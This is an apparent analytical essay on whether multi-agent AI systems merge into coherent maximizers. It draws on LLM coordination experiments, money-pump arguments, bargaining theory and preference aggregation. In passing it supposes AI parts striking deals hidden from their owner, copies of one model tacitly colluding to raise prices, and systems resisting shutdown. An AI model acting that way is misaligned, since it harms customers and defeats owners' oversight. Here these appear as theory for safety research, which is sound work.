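Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compare groups with individuals in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their game, two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain if the words match and lose if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own last few encounters. Over many rounds, the group usually settles on one word.

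To simulate large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities. Runs with the live models gave closely matching results. The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, some chosen because they concern sensitive subjects such as nationality or sexuality.

Groups sometimes strengthened a preference their members already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one when the members were neutral. Agents based on Llama 3.1 initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". We therefore can't tell from a group's choice what its members would choose alone. A neutral group can develop a bias through its members' reactions to failure. If agents that have just failed to match switch from the first word to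 the second more readily than the reverse, the group will drift towards the second word even if each agent is equally likely to start with either.

Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents at four increasing sizes settled on the same word in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs. In small groups, chance events early on can decide which word spreads, but beyond a certain size they no longer matter. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. If a large group reliably reverses its members' original preference, and we treat that preference as the right answer, the group's error is all bias and no variance.

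It's less clear that the group has failed. The agents earn the same score whichever word they all use, so none of them loses within the game. The outcome would still matter to someone who chose the model because of how it behaves when tested alone.

For two pairs of words, large Llama groups often didn't settle. Conflicting aims can't explain this, because two agents that meet always gain or lose together. The remaining possible explanations are randomness in the agents' choices and their limited memory. Flint and colleagues leave a systematic analysis to later work.

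### Which repairs anyone has tried

| System | Failure | Information and foresight | Common objective | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with one score (Jørgensen and colleagues) | can settle on the worse match | foresight repairs it | already present | not part of the analysis |
| Countries with a random dictator (Jørgensen and colleagues) | responses are unpredictable | not varied | choosing the highest sum repairs it | not part of the simulation |
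| Guessing groups (Riedl) | overshoot together | thinking about the others improved coordination | already present | not offered |
| Word-matching groups (Flint and colleagues) | reverse members' preferences, or don't settle | agents see only their own encounters | already present within each pair | not offered |

Both experiments with language models therefore involve agents whose aims agree. They are relevant to Cases 1 and 2, but they can't show what happens when agents have conflicting rewards, as in Cases 3 and 4. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Piatti and others as an example of agents that each act rationally and quickly exhaust a shared resource. This matches Case 4, where the repair is an enforceable limit on what each agent takes.

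An experimenter could use the four payoff tables directly by giving two agents a table each, letting them choose repeatedly, and adding the repairs in the order set out earlier. They would need to relabel the options between runs, because the order of presentation alone can change a model's choice.

Agreements among three or more agents need a further test, because two of them may gain by abandoning the third. Riedl's coalition test measures whether three agents together predict the group's next error better than any two of them do, not whether an agreement would last. Suppose three agents divide 12 points by majority vote. An equal split of 4, 4 and 4 loses to 6, 6 and 0, because the first two agents gain. That loses to 7, 0 and 5, which in turn loses to 0, 6 and 6. No division is safe, because some pair can always do better by leaving the third agent with less. More information wouldn't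 help, since all three already know every offer. If the agents stopped voting again only once they could sign a binding contract, the experimenter would know that they had lacked a way to enforce an agreement.

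## Drawing a forecast for AI systems made of many parts

People who expect composite systems to become coherent maximizers as their parts improve rely on an argument more than on experiments. Written out for a system made of parts, it has five steps:

1. A system whose choices fit no single utility function will accept some series of offers that costs it things it values and brings it nothing.
2. A capable system will notice such losses and correct itself, or its makers will correct it, or more coherent rivals will displace it.
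3. Capable systems will therefore come to choose as though they were maximizing the expected value of one utility function.
4. The same pressure acts on a composite system, so it will end up the same way as its parts improve.
5. Knowing this helps us predict what the system will do, for instance that it will gather resources and resist shutdown.

The organizational evidence is mainly relevant to step 4, but the earlier steps need checking first, because a system made of many parts can't inherit a pressure that doesn't exist.

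### How strong the pressure is

Thornley's objection to step 1 concerns incomplete preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that a money pump does work against agents with such preferences if the aim is only to predict behaviour, but finds a gap in the argument for continuity. For example, an AI system that counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same penny to escape a 0.01% risk. This violates continuity, but nobody has found a series of offers that leaves such a system with a certain loss.

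Some makers may want a system like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes that an AI assistant should rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task. No gamble on the task could then make up for disobeying the instruction, so the assistant's preferences would violate continuity by design.

Bales also doubts step 2. Companies compete in harsh markets, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies change their governing party, and with it their preferences, while competing with other states. Presumably outsiders rarely exploit these inconsistencies, or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. To money-pump a board, a trader has to know the members' rankings and control the things they want to swap. Swindlers usually find it easier to lie, make threats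 or use better information, and those methods work equally well on a victim with perfectly coherent preferences.

Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. Effort that goes into making an AI system's preferences consistent can't go into teaching it about financial markets. Calculating expected utilities exactly becomes intractable once a system distinguishes enough possible states of the world. A system with cyclic preferences may even have a reason to keep them. Suppose that the committee whose majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X hands its purchasing to a program with the consistent ranking X, Y, Z. The program will pay to replace Z with X, and the committee will have paid for a supplier that two of its three members like less. Bales makes the same point about why an AI system designing its own successor might keep cyclic preferences.

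Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, that development will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximizers, though not necessarily closely. The push will be strongest in situations the systems meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. On step 5, Bales agrees with Shah that the forecast is empty until somebody works out what sort of utility function to expect, for example by studying current training methods.

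Grace describes an assistant program that loses money because its preferences are incoherent. It buys its owner a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go in the mornings. Shah's construction would give a utility function that fits these choices, but Grace replies that the program's actual preferences matter, and if it really prefers having money to not having it, it has a reason to change.

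Grace also asks us to imagine two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the car. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither will let the other drive. We expect the second couple to settle the argument eventually and leave. The first couple ranks its present joint policy highest, while the second is a committee with vetoes. Grace argues that internal conflict gives a system a reason to change even when its behaviour looks unobjectionable. Grace doesn't know how strong this force is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

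The parts of a composite system may also have no reason to reform. The departments in Case 3 have none, so the pressure to change has to come from the owner or from a competitor without such a loop.

### What each diagnosis predicts

If a composite fails because its parts share an objective but get stuck on local optima, step 4 looks sound, because more computation lets the parts compare more distant joint policies and better communication lets them change policies together.

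The table shows how much this can help a firm with twelve fully interdependent decisions. The earlier counts of sticking points covered single changes, and the table extends them to firms that can change several decisions at once. In the last column, each of two departments can again veto any change that lowers its own score.

| Decisions the firm can change at once | Alternatives to compare | Sticking points, common objective | Sticking points, separate scores and vetoes |
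|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 315 | 1,002 |
| up to 2 | 78 | 52 | 257 |
| up to 3 | 298 | 14 | 86 |
| up to 4 | 793 | 5 | 37 |
| up to 12 | 4,095 | 1 | 9 |

With a common objective, enough search leaves one sticking point, the best policy, but with vetoes about nine remain however much the firm computes. The firm can't move between them because each move would hurt one department. Real systems also have more than twelve decisions. With 50 decisions there are about 10^15 joint policies, so an AI system made of many parts would keep some local optima even with a common objective and much more computing power.

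If the departments conflict as in Case 3, making them faster only speeds up the cycle. Two human departments that make one move a quarter between them would pay the contractor 4 points a year in fees, while two AI agents that make one move a minute would pay 1,440 a day. Giving each department more options may also make it harder for them to settle. By Heinrich and colleagues' formula for random payoffs, the chance that two players settle falls to about one in nine once each has 256 options. To stop the cycle, the owner has to change the rewards, or the departments have to find an agreement that both would keep.

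Case 4 leads to the most worrying forecast, because step 3 can come true without benefiting anyone. The firm consistently raises a score that nobody in it cares about. The harm grows with the number of parts. If there are ten departments, and each one's switch lowers every other department's score by 5 points, a department still gains 2 points from its own switch. But once all ten have switched, each scores 6 + 2 − 45 = −37, compared with 6 at the start.

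### Contracts that merge the parts

These predictions assume that the parts can't make binding deals. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that capable parts would make them, because parts that value resources won't pass up a guaranteed gain. Wentworth's second thoughts about committees with vetoes rest on the same idea, and he and Lorell have argued that such contracts fill in the missing preferences. If they are right, the parts of a composite will keep making deals until the whole has one utility function.

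The version of Case 1 with separate scores and vetoes is a good test. The firm is stuck at 00 because B vetoes the move to 11. Suppose that the departments can transfer points like money:

| | A's score | B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 11, no payment | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 11, A pays B 5 | 11 | 7 | 18 |

Both departments prefer the last row to the first, so B lifts its veto. Any payment between 4 and 10 would work. In general, if a change raises the total, the departments can divide the gain so that both do better, and if it lowers the total, no payment can leave both as well off as before. A firm that can always make such deals will therefore rank joint policies by the total, although neither department cares about it. The starting policy still affects who benefits. If the firm had started at 11, A would have kept all 16 points and paid nothing.

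When the departments can't transfer points, they can sometimes trade one decision for another. Suppose the firm will soon face either the move from 00 to 11 or its mirror image, which gives B 10 points and costs A 4, and that both are equally likely. Once they know which move it is, the department that would lose points will refuse. If they sign a contract beforehand to accept either move, each expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. The contract makes the firm act as though it were maximizing a weighted sum of the two scores, and any weight on A between 2/7 and 5/7 of the total is consistent with it.

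Case 4 needs only a penalty. If each department agrees to pay a fine of 3 for using a private format, switching away from 00 gives it 8 − 3 = 5 instead of 6, so it stays. Both would sign, because they get 6 each with the agreement and 3 each without it.

A contract merges only the preferences of those who sign it. For example, the two sellers who compete the price down to $4 could sign a contract to supply less. They would then behave more like a single maximizer, and their customers would be worse off. The owner of a composite system could be worse off in the same way if the system's parts make deals without the owner's knowledge.

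### Bargaining, secrets and broken promises

The parts of an AI system may fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit all of them. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models players who sign binding agreements, combine them into larger ones, and can later cancel them. The players do best in total when one agreement covers everyone. Heitzig proves that once they reach such an agreement, it lasts, even if any single member can cancel it.

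Whether the players always reach the full agreement is an open question. They do if there are only three of them, if they care little enough about the future, or if each of them prefers every version of the full agreement to every smaller arrangement. Otherwise they might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. Heitzig shows that such a cycle can't follow a fixed schedule, but hasn't ruled out a random one.

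The trouble is how to divide the gains. In the model, the members of a new agreement share whatever it adds to the situation in which they sign it. Applied to Case 4, with equal shares, this makes the moment of signing important:

| Joint policy when they sign | Scores before signing | Gain from moving to 00 | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A 8, B 1 | 3 | A 9.5, B 2.5 |
| 11 | A 3, B 3 | 6 | A 6, B 6 |

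Department A would like to sign at 10, but department B does better by refusing, switching to its private format and signing at 11. With two departments the delay is short, but with more, the advantage can keep passing from one to another, so that someone always prefers to wait.

Faster negotiators may make this worse. If the lack of a full agreement costs a group $1 million a day, refusing an offer for one more second costs only about $12. Heitzig points out that automated negotiators are in this situation, since their rounds take seconds. The rule for sharing gains can help. If the members of every agreement divide its long-term gains, and never lose from it as a group in the long run, the full agreement forms within n − 1 moves, where n is the number of players. The model also assumes that members can make payments of any size, and much of the argument that they will reach a full agreement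 depends on this.

Secrets are another obstacle. Suppose A knows only its own gain from moving to 11, and B knows only its own loss. A has a reason to understate its gain to pay less, and B has a reason to overstate its loss. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have such secrets and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without making someone trade at an expected loss or having an outsider add money.

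The size of the problem depends on how much the departments don't know. If A's gain and B's loss could each be anything from 0 to 20 points with equal probability, then under the best possible procedure they make the move only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 5. With a gain of 10, they would make the move if the loss were 4 but not if it were 6, and in the second case the firm would forgo 4 points. The departments would miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile moves, but because those are the least valuable ones, the firm would lose only about 16% of the possible gain. AI agents might avoid the problem if each could inspect the other's scoring rule and trust what it found.

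The parts also have to keep their promises. If A offers B 5 points every period, A can stop paying once the firm is at 11. B would then want to return to 00, but A also has a veto and would use it. If B foresees this, it will insist on payment in advance or on someone who can enforce the promise. A head office can enforce promises between its departments, and a single operator may be able to do the same for a team of agents by writing the terms into the software that runs them.

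### Parts that expect different things

The best theoretical support for a merger is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) summarize it in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, if the members of a group and the group itself all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group's utility function must be a weighted average of the members'. The theorem applies when everyone uses the same probabilities.

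Here is an example of what goes wrong when they don't. Department A wants the firm to expand and thinks demand has a 90% chance of rising. Department B wants the firm to shrink and thinks the chance is 10%. Each department scores 1 if the firm does what that department wants and 0 otherwise. Plan 1 is to expand if demand rises and shrink if it falls, and Plan 2 is the reverse. Both departments expect a score of 0.9 from Plan 1 and 0.1 from Plan 2, so both want Plan 1.

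Now try to describe the firm as one chooser, with a probability p that demand will rise, a utility x for expanding and a utility y for shrinking. It prefers Plan 1 only if

(2p − 1)(x − y) > 0

Either the firm thinks demand will probably rise and wants to expand, as A does, or it thinks demand will probably fall and wants to shrink, as B does. If it averages the two forecasts, p is 50% and the plans tie. If it combines A's forecast with B's wishes, it chooses Plan 2, which both departments reject.

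Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is general. When members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group that always follows their unanimous preferences has to take its probabilities or its utilities from one member. Under a slightly stronger unanimity requirement, no consistent group preferences exist.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, faults the unanimity requirement. He describes a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect foreign goods to end their old way of life, and welcome that. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to carry too little traffic to disturb it. Mongin argues that an outside body shouldn't count this agreement as a reason to build the bridge. But the citizens themselves would still vote for it, and the parts of a composite would still sign a deal that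 each expects to gain from.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what such a deal looks like. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to either, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about its colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

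No robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can do as well for both of them. Once the robot sees the cake, the colour doesn't affect either person's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat red and green differently. To do that well for both, a robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice gets the cake because her weight is now nine times Bob's.

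The robot is still a maximizer, though an unusual one. It acts as though a coin toss at the start had decided whether the world is as Alice believes and only Alice counts, or as Bob believes and only Bob counts. An observer who recorded only who got the cake would see it favour Alice one day and Bob the next. Merging by contract can therefore produce a system that looks incoherent to anyone who doesn't know what the parties believed when they signed.

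Some later theorists have preserved Harsanyi's result by requiring the group to follow its members' preferences only when they agree on the probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante need only near agreement, and their group maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with its beliefs treated separately. But the group may then turn down deals like Plan 1 that all its members want, which Soares thinks capable parts won't do.

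Many differences in belief come only from different information, and communication can remove those. Mongin gives an example with an urn that contains mostly black balls. Say 10% are white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, and so gives only a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. The average of their estimates is also 10%, even though they drew two white balls. If they told each other their estimates, both could work out that the number is even. Two agents that start from the same beliefs and share everything they learn therefore have no lasting reason to disagree about probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem can apply to them.

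### How far the comparison with firms holds

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* warns against treating firms as a model of highly capable AI. It argues that neither corporations nor the people in them meet the conditions for the coherence theorems. The people in a company have different interests, so an executive may pass up a profit for the company out of fear of personal prosecution. There is also no known way to combine many people's strategic judgement into something better. Thousands of Boeing engineers can design a better aircraft than any one of them could, but if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would have played little better than its strongest player. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies often choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would.

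Arbital's comparison is with a paperclip maximizer, a standard example of a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could improve its own algorithms, think faster than people, and put more computing power into one large mind instead of hiring people who have to talk to each other. It could also run "perfectly cooperative and coordinated copies of itself". If Arbital is right, the departments in Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations are a poor guide to a team of copies, because the copies wouldn't have departmental interests to defend.

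But a paperclip maximizer has a single goal by definition, and composite systems may not come to have one. Copies of a model share their training but may still have different aims when they work. If a developer rewards each copy for its own part of a task, the copies have departmental rewards, and Cases 3 and 4 can occur between them. Two agents with the same score can also settle on the worse of two matches, as Jørgensen and colleagues showed, unless each expects the other to respond to its choice.

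Similarity itself helps in some cases and hurts in others. Suppose that two identical copies face the same choice, and each knows that the other will reason its way to the same answer. They then need to compare only 00 and 11:

| Case | Total at 00 | Total at 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, common objective | 12 | 18 | both choose 1 and reach the best policy |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | they collide whatever they choose |
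| 4 | 12 | 6 | both choose 0 and keep the shared format |

Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy ought to reason like this, since its choice doesn't cause the other copy's choice. If copies do reason this way, they can solve Case 4 without a contract. In Case 2, the problem is that the copies are alike. Independent coin tosses would give them 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11 on average, while a label assigning the job to one copy would give them 16. Consistent with this, Riedl's guessing groups coordinated better when the agents had distinct personas.

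Arbital also considers one version of Case 4 unlikely in firms. A board might conceivably commit to a course that would destroy all its members, but companies seldom act in a unified way against the personal interests of everyone involved, because those people would balk. That is plausible for disasters that everybody can see coming, but less so for smaller losses, as the carmaker's teams that chase their tails and the sellers who oversupply their market suggest. Software agents might also lack the private interests that make people balk.

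### One instruction or many owners

The forecast is most plausible for copies of one model that work under one instruction and one reward. They can have the same aim and starting beliefs, and their operator can let them share what they learn and can enforce any agreement between them. Their remaining failures should mostly be missed options and collisions, as in Cases 1 and 2, which better search and communication reduce. Whether the result serves the operator depends on the instruction. A team that pursues a badly chosen reward coherently is worse for the operator than one whose members get in each other's way.

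Agents that serve different owners face every obstacle to a merger at once. Each has to protect its owner's secrets, and no head office can enforce their promises to each other. Their owners may hold different beliefs and may be able to withdraw from an agreement at any time. Heitzig considers withdrawal by a single party the realistic rule for treaties between states, and can't say whether a full agreement must eventually form under that rule when negotiation is also fast. A system of these agents may be better described as a market or a set of treaties than as a single maximizer, even if every agent is very capable.

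Copies of one model will sometimes work for different owners. If the two competing sellers both left their decisions to the same model, and each copy expected the other to reason the same way, both copies would supply less and each seller would earn more. The price would rise without any contract or message between them.
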